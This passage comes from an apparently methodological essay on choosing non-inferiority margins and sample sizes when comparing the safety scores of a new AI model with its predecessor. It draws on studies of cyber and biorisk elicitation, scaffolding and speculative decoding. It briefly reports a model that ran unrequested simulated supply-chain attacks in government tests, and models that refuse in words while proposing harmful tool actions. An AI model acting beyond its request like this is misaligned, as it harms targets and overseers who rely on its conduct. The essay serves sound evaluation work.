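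Goemans and colleagues want developers to support the link with expert opinion or with experiments that compare test results with real skill. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), Vaccaro, Song and colleagues suggest a numerical standard for safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. Performance on the safe task should predict performance on similar tasks with, for example, an *R*² above 0.25 in data that researchers did not use to fit the prediction. An *R*² of 0.25 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained, which may be good enough for choosing between two tasks but is much too weak for converting a one-point difference into an amount of harm.

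*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, a pilot study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), examines how an AI model's score relates to an attacker's chance of success. Cybersecurity experts considered a criminal group that uses targeted emails to enter a large company's computer systems and then installs malicious software. The researchers told them that, without AI, the group had a 25% chance of successfully developing and installing the software. They then showed the experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if its AI model could solve that task but nothing harder.

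The estimates were 30% to 35% for the models of early 2025 and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts finished the exercise, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question.

The experts had worked in two groups, which disagreed about what the tasks showed. For a task that had taken humans about four hours, three experts in one group put the chance of success at 55% to 60%, while two in the other put it at 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would benefit greatly from a model that has it. The second thought that self-contained exercises are too unlike the messy work of developing real malware. The first group's estimates are 30 to 35 percentage points above the 25% starting point, and the second group's are 8 points above it. An evaluator who accepted the first view would therefore need a margin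 about a quarter as large as one who accepted the second.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues acknowledge that more hacking exercises would not resolve this disagreement. They recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as *uplift studies*, which compare what people achieve with and without an AI model.

A surrogate may also miss part of the danger. Murray, Quarks and colleagues used Cybench and BountyBench, a test based on real software vulnerabilities, to estimate how AI changes the risk in nine types of cyberattack. They had no suitable test of social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). Yet the largest increase in risk they estimated from the AI models of late 2025 was in phishing by amateur attackers. A candidate could become much better at writing deceptive emails without improving on either test, and would pass the comparison at any margin.

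### From success to the number of attempts

The formula uses the same *N* for both models, but a more useful model may attract more people who want to misuse it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues calculate the risk of an attack by multiplying the number of attackers, each attacker's attempts per year, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. AI increased all four quantities in at least some of their scenarios, and none was consistently the most important. The number of attacks rose most in the phishing and data-breach scenarios.

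Even a modest rise in harmful requests can use up most of the margin. In the invented example, the reference leads to 4 events a year. If the candidate attracts 10% more harmful requests and complies with the same 4% of them, it leads to 4.4 events. That uses 0.4 of the 0.5 extra events tolerated, and the margin falls from 0.5 percentage points to about 0.09. If the candidate attracts 12.5% more requests, no margin remains.

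The value of *q* can change too, because a more capable model may give more useful harmful answers. If *q* doubles, a candidate that still complies with 4% of requests leads to 8 events a year. To stay within 4.5 events a year, it could comply with at most 2.25%. A propensity margin calculated from the reference's *q* is therefore valid only if the capability comparison has shown that the candidate is not materially more capable.

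A developer can estimate *N* from requests to its own service, but it is harder to know what the people making them would have done without the model. Someone the candidate refuses may get the same answer from a competitor's model, in which case the refusal prevents little harm. Koessler and colleagues consider it unclear whether the baseline should include other companies' models. If every developer includes them, each can justify a dangerous release on the grounds that its competitors' models would cause the harm anyway.

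Expert estimates of these quantities vary widely. Nine experts gave estimates for one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about the probabilities of success, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI model became more capable. Murray, Quarks and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because probabilities, unlike quantities, cannot exceed 1.

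For the other eight scenarios, a language model playing several experts made the estimates. It was also tried on the ransomware scenario, where it estimated a much smaller increase in total risk than the humans had, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Such a disagreement would move the margin from one row of the earlier table to the next. No verifiable data connect a benchmark score to the increase in any of these factors, so nobody can say whether the humans or the language model came closer.

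### From attempts to severity

*H* counts every event equally, although some attacks do far more damage than others. If *L* is the largest tolerable increase in annual damage and *D* is the average damage per event, the formula becomes

δ = *L* / (*N* × *q* × *D*).

The average cost per attack has to include rare disasters. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 attacks cost $100,000 each and the remaining one costs $1 billion. The average is then about $1.1 million, eleven times the cost of a typical attack, so a margin based on the typical attack would be eleven times too large. Murray, Quarks and colleagues expect the damage from real attacks to follow a similar pattern, and acknowledge that their method does not estimate the extreme cases separately. Their estimates may also err toward overstating harm, because they leave out any improvement in defences.

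Rare disasters make up most of the risk from biological weapons. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 general forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The increase of 1.2 percentage points corresponds to 1,200 expected deaths a year, although in most years there would be no deaths.

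An average may therefore poorly describe what people will tolerate. Regulators in other industries often set separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many, according to Koessler and colleagues. AI evaluators could set one *H* for frequent, limited harms and another for catastrophes, so that a reduction in fraud cannot offset a higher chance of an epidemic.

### Absolute and relative margins near zero

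The formula gives a margin in percentage points that does not depend on the reference's compliance rate. Koessler and colleagues also want developers to express added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% increase in heart attack deaths is many more deaths than a 5% increase in shark attack deaths. The ratio limits for diabetes drugs had the same weakness. The next table compares a margin of 0.5 points with a ratio of 1.5, using the invented values of *N* and *q*.

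| Reference complies with | Highest candidate rate, margin of 0.5 points | Highest candidate rate, ratio of 1.5 | Additional events a year at a ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.15% | 0.05 |
| 4% | 4.5% | 6% | 2 |
| 30% | 30.5% | 45% | 15 |

The ratio allows 300 times as many additional events in the last row as in the first. The 0.5-point margin allows 0.5 additional events in every row, but in the first row that means the candidate can comply six times as often as the reference.

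A ratio also fails when the reference's rate is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as people's performance with an AI model divided by their performance without it. If nobody can do a task unaided, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new capability. This rule is sensible for tasks like synthesising a virus, but it works less well for compliance rates. If a reference complies with none of 2,000 requests and a candidate complies with one, the observed ratio is infinite, but the reference's true rate could be as high as 0.18%.

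The absolute margin has a different problem near zero. Attackers can try again, so a small increase in the compliance rate can greatly raise their chance of success. Suppose an attacker sends the same request 100 times and each answer is independent of the others. If the model complies 0.1% of the time, the attacker has a 9.5% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. At 0.6%, the chance is 45%. The same half-point increase from 10% to 10.5% makes practically no difference, because the attacker is almost certain to succeed at either rate.

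Changing to a ratio of compliance rates would make the margin stricter near zero, but only by coincidence. An evaluator who expects persistent attackers should measure how often they succeed within a realistic number of tries, then set an absolute margin on that rate.

### Why a point changes in value along a capability scale

A capability score needs an additional step, because the share of test tasks that a model solves is not the share of real attacks that would succeed with its help. The relationship between the two may not be linear. In the Cybench study, several experts said that the two hardest tasks required a different level of ability from the other three. Two experts also gave a criminal group a lower chance of success with a model whose hardest solvable task took humans about two hours than with one whose hardest solvable task took 42 minutes.

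The same rise in a model's test score can add very different amounts to its chance of completing an attack, depending on the starting score. In a hypothetical attack with five steps, all of which must succeed, let the model's score be its chance of completing each step. A rise in score from 50% to 55% increases the chance of a complete attack from 3.1% (0.5⁵) to 5.0%, or about 2 percentage points. A rise from 90% to 95% increases it from 59% to 77%, or about 18 points.

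If the largest tolerable increase in completed attacks is 2 percentage points, the margin is about 5.2 points for a reference that scores 50% and 0.6 points for one that scores 90%. An evaluator who kept using a margin calculated for an earlier model would allow much more harm than intended as models improved.

Risk can also rise suddenly as the score increases. If every attack depends on one difficult step, a model can gain many points on easier tasks without becoming more dangerous until it solves that step. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues recommend that benchmarks record how difficult each task is, so that developers can check whether a small gain in the score reflects a large gain in ability. Anyone setting a capability margin should at least state the reference score to which it applies.

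### Choosing the smallest increase that matters

Statisticians outside medicine face the same problem when they choose a *smallest effect size of interest*, the smallest effect worth caring about. Patra and Jha cite Lakens and colleagues (2018), among others, for the practice of specifying this effect first and then using an equivalence test to show that the true effect is smaller. Researchers commonly choose the smallest effect size of interest by anchoring it to an outcome people already understand, asking experts, or comparing costs and benefits.

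Vaccaro and colleagues apply the idea to AI and recommend planning uplift studies around the "smallest effect size of safety concern". Their example is a ratio of 5, meaning that people perform at least five times as well with the model as without it. This seems much too large for biological risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future laboratory trial found that AI made people five times as successful. If the risk without AI is 0.3% a year and an outbreak kills 100,000 people, as in the earlier survey, a doubling adds 300 expected deaths a year.

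Anchoring the margin to a tolerable increase in harm requires data that connect scores with outcomes. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, so that developers do not have to repeat a long human study for every new model. Suppose each additional benchmark point is associated with a 0.05 rise in the uplift ratio, and the largest tolerable rise is 0.2. The margin is then 4 points. Estimating the slope would require uplift studies on many models, and the relationship might not hold for later models.

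Anchoring is probably more practical for propensity scores. A developer that runs its own service can sample real conversations to estimate how many harmful requests it receives and how often the model complies. It can also investigate some cases in which users acted on the answers. These data would give *N* and a rough value of *q* for frequent harms such as fraud. They would not help with models that people run on their own computers.

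Expert elicitation is often the only option for capability scores, because the harm may lie in the future or be too dangerous to reproduce. It gives an evaluator a few points on the curve from score to harm, but not the slope between them. In the survey on epidemic risk, the estimated risk rises by 1.2 percentage points if AI matches the virologists' score. If the reference scores 20 points lower and leaves the risk at 0.3%, a straight line between the two estimates rises by 0.06 percentage points for each point on the virology test. If the largest tolerable increase in risk is also 0.06 percentage points, the margin is 1 point on the test. The straight line is an assumption, and the experts' estimate also depended on capabilities other than the virology score.

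Eliciting good estimates from experts is slow. Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 experts to recruit nine, and each of the nine had to provide 50 sets of estimates in a round for a single scenario. However, new evidence can narrow the disagreement. After the forecasters saw the results of a mid-2025 laboratory trial and one another's answers, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together, and most lowered theirs slightly.

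A cost-benefit comparison estimates how much additional harm the new product's advantages would justify. In an example from Patra and Jha, a school district decides that a reading app must raise scores by at least 0.2 standard deviations to be worth the licence fees and the teachers' time. Suppose the candidate AI model would bring its users an additional $5 million a year in benefits and each harmful event costs $20 million. The yearly benefits equal the cost of 0.25 events, so *H* is at most 0.25 and the margin in the original example falls to 0.25 points.

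This method suits propensity scores for ordinary harms. A developer can usually make a model comply with fewer harmful requests by making it more cautious, and can then measure how many legitimate requests it also refuses. With capability scores, the benefits and the dangers often come from the same ability, and the benefits are harder to measure. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators adopted aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths and used company revenue to measure the benefits. Revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery. The comparison also does not show whether the people who benefit also bear the risk. For a possible epidemic, its result would depend almost entirely on a guess about the worst case.

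## Margins researchers have set on AI safety scores, and whether they set them in advance

Few evaluators have the estimates needed to derive a margin from a tolerable amount of harm. The margins that researchers have published for AI safety scores are mostly round numbers between 2 and 5 percentage points, with little explanation. Some of these researchers compared two ways of running the same model rather than a candidate with its predecessor.

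### Two points for a change of scaffold

A scaffold is software built around a language model. It might divide up the model's task, give it tools or make it check its answers. Safety tests usually question a model directly, although many products run the model inside a scaffold. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put the same questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user thinks), truthfulness, and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

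Gringras tested for equivalence with a margin of 2 points in either direction, calling this the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision and noting that it is smaller than the spread between models on any of the four benchmarks. The first reason connects the margin to a decision but doesn't show how much harm a 2-point change would cause, and a developer might care about a much smaller change in a model's help with weapons than in its flattery. The second reason is weaker, since a wide spread may only mean that some of the models are unsafe.

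Two of the scaffolds passed when results were averaged over all models and benchmarks. One lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools, and the other has a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. Each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, with a 90% confidence interval that stayed within 2 points. The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts for separate calls to the model and then combines the results. It lowered the share by 7.3 points.

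The averages hide large differences between benchmarks and between models. The critic scaffold lowered the score for social bias by 7.6 points and raised the score for truthfulness by 4.1. Across the benchmarks, it lowered GPT-5.2's score by 3.9 points and raised Llama 4's by 3.8, so a developer who runs only GPT-5.2 would be wrong to rely on the pooled result.

When Gringras tested each scaffold on each benchmark separately, only 4 of the 12 comparisons were equivalent. Some of the others failed because the scaffold improved the score by too much, which would not count against it in a non-inferiority test. The table applies both tests to the 90% intervals Gringras reports, at the main margin and at the three other margins the study used as checks.

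| Margin | Equivalent, of 12 comparisons | Non-inferior, of 12 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 5 |
| 2 points | 4 | 8 |
| 3 points | 5 | 8 |
| 5 points | 6 | 8 |

Four comparisons fail the non-inferiority test even with a 5-point margin, so choosing 2, 3 or 5 points doesn't change the test's results here. A 1-point margin would have changed the result for three comparisons and for both scaffolds that passed on average.

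### Three points for speculative decoding

Speculative decoding makes a language model faster by having a small "draft" model propose the next few words, which the large model then accepts or rejects. If the draft model is less safe, its tendencies might affect the final answer. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared answers produced with and without a draft model, with the large model set to always choose its most probable next word.

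The study defines a test for this purpose and sets its equivalence margin at 3 points. In the main experiment, 25 of 27 comparisons passed. In the other two, both versions got the top score, where the usual formula for a confidence interval does not work. Kadadekar does not count these as failures, which is reasonable, but an evaluator should decide beforehand how to treat such cases.

Comparing the answers directly gives better evidence than the 25 passes. The main experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 7.4 to 8.3 points, depending on the pair of models, and even 7.4 points is more than twice the margin. In one part of the experiment, about 91% of 2,859 answers were identical to the character with and without the draft model, and only 10 of the rest received a different safety classification. Kadadekar also trained a draft model to favor harmful answers. The output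 with that model was the same as with an ordinary draft model in all 4,006 cases, as the theory predicts, because the large model must accept every word.

### A difference of −0.2% in a safety case

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, apply their method to a government system that scores bids for public contracts. Two people normally review each bid, and a pilot replaced one of them with an AI model. On 200 synthetic bids, the rate of inconsistent reviews was 3.0% for two humans and 2.8% for a human and the AI. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new arrangement is "no worse" based on this difference of −0.2 percentage points, which is less than half a bid out of 200.

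They stated a tolerance, which they describe as a predefined threshold of 5%, but compared it with the 2.8% rate itself instead of the difference between the two rates. The threshold is therefore absolute, and the result would have been the same if the human reviewers had been inconsistent only 1% of the time.

If the two rates are shares of independent bids, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3.5 to +3.1 points. The AI arrangement would pass a non-inferiority test at a margin of 5 points and fail at 2 or 3. Passing at 5 points would mean little, because that margin would allow inconsistent reviews to rise from 3% to almost 8%.

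Lee and colleagues' general template for such comparisons is sounder than their example because it requires the difference to be below a margin with a stated level of confidence. Their template for updates to an existing system is weaker. It requires "no statistically significant degradation" on safety benchmarks and monitoring indicators that stay within limits declared in advance. A developer could meet the first condition by testing very few cases.

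### Rejecting any observed increase

An evaluator might try to avoid choosing a margin by refusing any increase. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a system that automatically revises a model's safety instructions and rejects a revision if the share of unsafe answers on 90 test items rises. It initially rejected one revision because a technical error had removed one result, so 1 unsafe answer in 89 counted as an increase over 1 in 90.

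This rule is less strict than it looks because it compares observed rates without accounting for chance. Suppose the reference gave 1 unsafe answer in 90, and the candidate's true rate is also 1 in 90. If its answers are independent, the candidate will give two or more unsafe answers, and so fail, about 26% of the time. A candidate with twice that true rate will pass about 40% of the time.

An unchanged model can score worse when it is retested, so an evaluator who rejected every observed increase in harmful compliance would sometimes reject the reference model itself. In *SafeStart* (2026), a study of cheaper ways to run language models, researchers repeatedly gave the same models the same 472 harmful requests in a different order. Small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations changed some of the answers. Across 84 comparisons, the net change in harmful compliance reached 2.75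 percentage points, or 13 requests.

### Comparisons between one release and the next

Developers can also compare a new model with its predecessor without stating a tolerance, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5 Instant, but readers then cannot tell how large an increase the developer would have accepted. Refusals can also complicate comparisons between releases. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) rated how harmful the answers of eight models were, including older and newer versions from the same developers. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model refused slightly more often. A refusal received the lowest harm rating, so a model could get a good average by refusing often, even if its other answers were no safer. The study therefore recommends reading harm ratings together with refusal rates. An evaluator setting a margin on the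 average rating would first have to decide whether to count an improvement due only to extra refusals.

Sometimes the difference between releases is so large that the exact margin hardly matters. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported results for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, the model carried out a simulated attack that nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The 22.9-point increase is more than four times the largest margin in any of these studies. Since the upper end of a confidence interval cannot lie below the observed difference, Astra would have failed at 2, 3 or 5 points regardless of the number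 of runs.

### What to record before testing the candidate

When differences are smaller, an evaluator can often change the result by changing a detail of the test. Fixing the margin in advance therefore helps little if the evaluator can still choose among graders or prompt sets afterwards. The table shows what a protocol might record before anyone tests the candidate.

| Decision | Invented example |
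|---|---|
| Metric | Share of 10,000 harmful requests for which the model gives real help, in words or by using a tool |
| Reference | The exact version now in service, tested again alongside the candidate |
| Prompts and elicitation | The full list of requests, system prompt, tools, length limit and number of attempts |
| Grader | One fixed version of a grading model and its instructions, with a human check of 500 answers |
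| Confidence level and analysis | Two-sided 95% interval for the difference, pairing the two models' results on each request |
| Margin | 1 point, with the reasoning behind it |
| Consequence of failing | No release, and a new test only after a documented change to the model, on new requests |

If there are 1,000,000 harmful requests a year and each harmful answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the margin in this example would allow one additional harmful event a year. Writing down these assumptions lets other people challenge them before they know whether the candidate will pass.

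The metric needs an exact definition because a model can refuse in words and still act. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that can use software tools, counts a response as a violation if the model proposes a harmful action, even when the accompanying text is a refusal. The protocol also has to specify how to treat responses on which the grader gives no usable verdict. Bonás and colleagues leave these unlabelled and do not count them as safe. If a grader tends to give no verdict on the most harmful responses, discarding those responses could make a dangerous candidate look better than its reference.

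"The current model" is too vague to identify the reference model. Gringras excluded 2,000 results labelled Gemini 3 Pro because the provider had served Gemini 2.5 Pro instead. A similar mistake in a non-inferiority test could replace the reference with an older, more dangerous model, making it easier for the new model to pass. The evaluator should also rerun the reference model instead of copying its old score, since the test conditions may have changed.

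Question format can change scores by more than the differences the margin is meant to detect. Gringras gave five models matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of non-sycophantic answers was 34% on the multiple-choice questions and 53% on the open-ended ones. GPT-5.2 scored highest on the multiple-choice version and Claude Opus 4.6 on the open-ended one. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because the two formats required different scoring methods. A 2-point margin is meaningful only if the evaluator has first fixed both the question format and the scoring method.

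Graders change too, especially if they are language models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals. One update made the grader more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. After another, from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of 300 proposals received the same score as one another. If a safety grader became equally lenient, or stopped distinguishing between answers, a worse candidate could pass. A developer that has to replace the grader should rescore both models' answers with the new one.

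The protocol should state the confidence level of the interval that must lie below the margin, and whether the calculation pairs the two models' results on each request. Gringras used 90% intervals. The 95% intervals that drug regulators use are about a fifth wider, so they are harder to fit within the same margin.

Finally, a failed test needs a consequence. The FDA's 2008 rules for diabetes drugs, for example, attached one to each range of results. Without such a rule, an AI developer could call a failed test inconclusive and release the model anyway, or repeat the test until the model passed.

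### Margins fixed first and cutoffs chosen afterwards

Gringras recorded the 2-point margin, the hypotheses and the scoring rules on the Open Science Framework, a public registry of research plans, before collecting the data. This gives readers good reason to believe the results did not influence the margin. Lee and colleagues also call their 5% threshold predefined, but readers need a dated record to verify this.

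Gringras made some changes after registering the plan, adding a sixth model and replacing the planned statistical model with a simpler one. The original sycophancy questions turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, so Gringras replaced them and registered an addendum. The paper lists its departures from the plan in a table. The conclusion about the two scaffolds that passed seems fairly secure, because it also holds with wider intervals calculated without accounting for the pairing of the results.

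Zhang and Yang divided their study into six stages and froze each stage's prompts, settings and analysis code before obtaining any of its scores. They later made 17 amendments, documenting each one before looking at the result it affected. This approach would suit developers, who cannot plan every detail months in advance but can still avoid changing a test after seeing how a candidate performed.

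*Confidence Is Not a Promise* labels each of its main claims by whether the analysis was planned. "Confirmatory" claims were part of a preregistration, while "registered" claims rest on analyses that the researcher wrote down before the runs but still considers exploratory. The remaining claims are labeled "exploratory" or "descriptive". The paper's non-inferiority comparisons are registered, so they deserve more trust than an analysis devised afterwards and less than a confirmatory one.

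In addition to the 3-point margin, Kadadekar's speculative decoding study required Cohen's *h* to be below 0.1. Cohen's *h* measures the difference between two rates, giving more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. Kadadekar chose the 0.1 cutoff after finding that the largest value in 17 comparisons of refusal rates was 0.024, and calls this choice circular and a real methodological weakness.

As a check, Kadadekar derived a cutoff of 0.097 from 10 of the comparisons and found that the other 7 were far below it. This is only modest reassurance, because all 17 results were already known. It is more reassuring that the late choice did not change the conclusion, since the results would also have passed at 0.2, a conventional cutoff for trivial effects that was not derived from the data.

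A conventional cutoff still does not establish that a difference is harmless. If a reference complies with 4% of harmful requests, an *h* of 0.1 would let a candidate comply with 6.2%, and an *h* of 0.2 would let it comply with 8.8%. By convention, the second difference would count as trivial, even though the candidate would give more than twice as many harmful answers as the reference.

### The tightest margin the data allow

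A candidate passes at any margin above the upper end of the confidence interval. In the earlier example with 2,000 requests per model, that upper end was 1.9 points. After seeing it, a developer could pick the next round number and announce that the candidate was "non-inferior at a margin of 2 points".

The announcement would add no information to the interval. The test's 2.5% error limit would no longer apply, because the developer could have chosen a margin to fit any result. The tightest margin also depends on the size of the evaluation. With 40,000 requests per model, it would fall to about 0.9 points, although the observed difference between the models would be no smaller.

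The upper end of the interval still bounds how much worse the candidate may be. A customer who had already decided to tolerate 3 points could accept the candidate on that basis, but one who tolerated only 1 point could not. Evaluators should therefore publish the whole interval even when they have fixed a margin in advance.

Zhang and Yang report several of their findings with "exclusion bounds", the thresholds at or above which their data rule out an effect. They tested whether old and new graders would disagree less if both received the same background facts about each proposal. The estimated reduction in disagreement was 0.06 standard deviations, and the data ruled out a reduction of 0.143 or more. Readers have to decide for themselves whether a reduction just below that bound would matter.

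The inputs to an argument about harm are so uncertain that a developer who has seen the test result could find an argument to fit almost any result. A developer who already knew that the interval ended at 1.9 could assume that 1 in 40,000 harmful answers leads to harm, which in the earlier calculation gives a margin of exactly 2 points. A sound argument is no worse for being made after the test, but critics could not tell whether the developer had estimated the 1 in 40,000 figure or picked it to fit.

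## How small a margin an evaluation can test

Fixing a margin in advance achieves little if the evaluation is too small to test it, because the confidence interval will be so wide that a candidate exactly as safe as its reference will usually fail. Evaluators can work out beforehand how many requests or tasks they need.

### Sample size and power

The *power* of a test is the probability that an acceptable candidate passes. Planners usually assume that the candidate and the reference have the same true rate, *p*, and often aim for a power of 90%. If each model receives its own independent sample of requests, the number needed per model is

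n = (z_α + z_β)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ².

Here z_α is 1.96, which limits wrong passes to 2.5%, and z_β is 1.28, which gives a power of 90%. If both models comply with 4% of harmful requests and the margin is 2 points, the calculation is

(1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.02² ≈ 2,000.

The table gives the result for smaller margins and for a higher rate.

| Margin | Requests per model if both comply with 4% | Requests per model if both comply with 30% |
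|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| 1 point | 8,100 | 44,000 |
| 0.5 points | 32,000 | 177,000 |
| 0.1 points | 807,000 | 4.4 million |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of requests an evaluation needs. That number also depends on the compliance rate, because results vary more when the rate is closer to 50%. For the same margin, testing a model that complies with 30% of harmful requests takes more than five times as many requests as testing one that complies with 4%.

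With only 2,000 requests per model, an equally safe candidate would pass at a margin of 1 point about 36% of the time. The test would still protect the public, because a candidate that is 1 point worse would pass only 2.5% of the time. But most equally safe candidates would fail, which would give the developer a strong reason to seek a wider margin.

The two models may not be equally safe. The FDA notes that a slightly better drug needs a smaller trial and a slightly worse one needs a larger trial. Similarly, making the candidate model safer reduces the number of requests the evaluation needs. Suppose the reference complies with 4% of requests and the margin is 1 point. A candidate with a true rate of 3.5% needs about 3,400 requests per model for 90% power. One with a true rate of 4.5% needs about 34,000, because it is only half a point from the margin.

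### Giving both models the same items

Evaluators can often reduce these numbers by giving both models the same requests. Only the requests on which the models differ then affect the comparison. Let *w* be the share of requests on which exactly one of the two models gives a harmful answer. If the models are equally safe overall, the formula becomes

n = (z_α + z_β)² × w / δ².

Two unrelated models that each comply with 4% of requests would differ on about 7.7% of them, and the formula would again give 8,100 requests for a margin of 1 percentage point. For two models with the same compliance rates that differ on only 3% of requests, about 3,200 requests are enough.

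The gain can be much larger when the two systems are nearly identical. In Kadadekar's study of speculative decoding, only 10 of 2,859 answers in one part of the experiment received a different safety classification. With so few differences, an evaluation of that size could test a margin of roughly 0.4 points.

An evaluator has to estimate *w* before the main test. Hong and colleagues show how to plan an evaluation from a pilot study, but a small pilot gives a very uncertain estimate. If two models differ on 6 of 200 pilot requests, the 95% interval for *w* runs from about 1.1% to 6.4%. Testing a margin of 1 point would then take between about 1,200 and 6,700 requests, and a cautious evaluator would plan for the larger number.

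The evaluator should also set the sample size before the main test begins. The FDA suggests that companies monitor the overall event rate during a trial, without looking at the groups separately, and enlarge the trial if events are unexpectedly rare. But the EMA warns in its draft that such adjustments can substantially increase the chance of a false pass in a non-inferiority comparison, and it wants companies to avoid them unless they use statistical methods designed to control that error.

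Pairing helps less with capability scores because the test suites are small. Suppose a suite has 40 tasks, and exactly one of the two models solves the task in a fifth of cases. The smallest margin that the evaluator can test with 90% power is

(1.96 + 1.28) × √(0.2 / 40) ≈ 0.23,

or 23 percentage points. Without pairing, it would be about 33 points for models that solve 30% of tasks.

In the earlier example, the reference solved 30% of cyberattack tasks and the developer's threshold was 50%, leaving 20 points of headroom. The smallest margin this suite can reliably test is 23 points, which is more than the entire headroom. Testing a margin of half the headroom (10 points) would need about 210 tasks, and a quarter (5 points) would need about 840. Experts have to design and check each task, so a suite of that size is much harder to produce than a few thousand harmful requests.

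### Related items and repeated runs

These formulas treat every item as independent. But evaluators often turn one scenario into many requests by changing the wording or language, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest. Statisticians call such a group of related items a *cluster*.

Suppose an evaluator writes 810 scenarios and makes 10 versions of each, for a total of 8,100 requests. If the results for two versions of the same scenario correlate at 0.3, the variance is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as it would be with independent requests. The 8,100 requests then provide about as much information as 2,200 independent ones, and the smallest testable margin rises from 1 point to about 1.9.

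Ignoring the clusters is worse than having too little data, because it makes the test too easy to pass. In this example, the calculated interval would be about half as wide as it should be, so a candidate that is worse by exactly 1 point would pass about 15% of the time instead of 2.5%.

Hong and colleagues add up the results within each cluster and calculate the variance from the differences between clusters. Their method allows any pattern of dependence within a cluster, as long as the clusters are independent and none dominates the data. In their simulations, intervals calculated this way contained the true value about as often as they should, while ordinary intervals were too narrow.

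Running the same task many times creates clusters as well. More runs reduce the effect of chance on each task's result, but they do not show how the models would do on other tasks. If half of the variance in the 40-task suite comes from chance between runs and half from real differences between tasks, running every task 10 times lowers the smallest testable margin from 23 points to 17. Even an unlimited number of runs would lower it only to 16. An evaluator who wrongly counted the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would think the suite could test a margin of 7 points.

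If the evaluator claims only that the candidate is no worse on these 40 tasks, they could treat only the variation between runs as error. This is rarely what people want to know about a dangerous capability, because attackers will choose their own tasks.

### Fifteen tasks and a 10-point margin

Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) ran into this problem in *Stateful CARS*, which tests a guard for customer-service AI agents. The guard remembers which tool calls have failed and blocks similar calls on later tasks. To find out whether it made the agents less successful, they set a margin of 10 percentage points in advance, then analysed six versions of the comparison on the same 15 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which agents use tools to help a simulated customer.

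The six versions produced 90 pairs of runs, but these covered only 15 independent tasks. The interval for the change in success was −8.9 to +8.9 points when Shihab and colleagues treated the pairs as independent, and −8.9 to +10.0 points when they resampled whole tasks.

Higher scores are better here, so the guard passes if the lower end of the interval is above −10. The combined result appears to pass by about 1 point. Shihab and colleagues still conclude, rightly, that 15 tasks cannot certify non-inferiority. The combined figure averages over different models, and four of the six versions failed when tested separately because their intervals were too wide. Two versions with the same configuration changed the success rate by 13.3 points in opposite directions.

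The results for single models show that 15 tasks are too few to test a small margin. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent completed 7 tasks without the guard and 8 with it. The outcomes differed on 5 tasks, and the interval for the change ran from −24 to +30 points. If outcomes differed equally often on a larger set, testing a margin of 10 points would take about 350 tasks, but the full retail section of τ-bench has only 115. Shihab and colleagues estimate that the study would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks as it had.

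In such a small set, a single task can also account for most of a measured difference. With an older model, Haiku 3, invalid tool calls fell from 36 to 25 when the guard was on. Without the most influential task, the reduction would have been 1 call instead of 11.

### Rates near zero

The usual confidence interval fails when a model gives no harmful answers. The estimated standard error is then zero, which would imply that the evaluator knows the true rate exactly. The evaluator can avoid this by using an *exact bound*, which is the highest the true rate could be before a result of no harmful answers became very unlikely.

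Suppose a model gives no harmful answers in 300 independent trials. If its true rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. At the stricter 2.5% error level usual for non-inferiority tests, the bound is about 1.2%. When none of n trials produces a harmful answer, the bound is roughly 3/n at the 5% level and 3.7/n at the 2.5% level.

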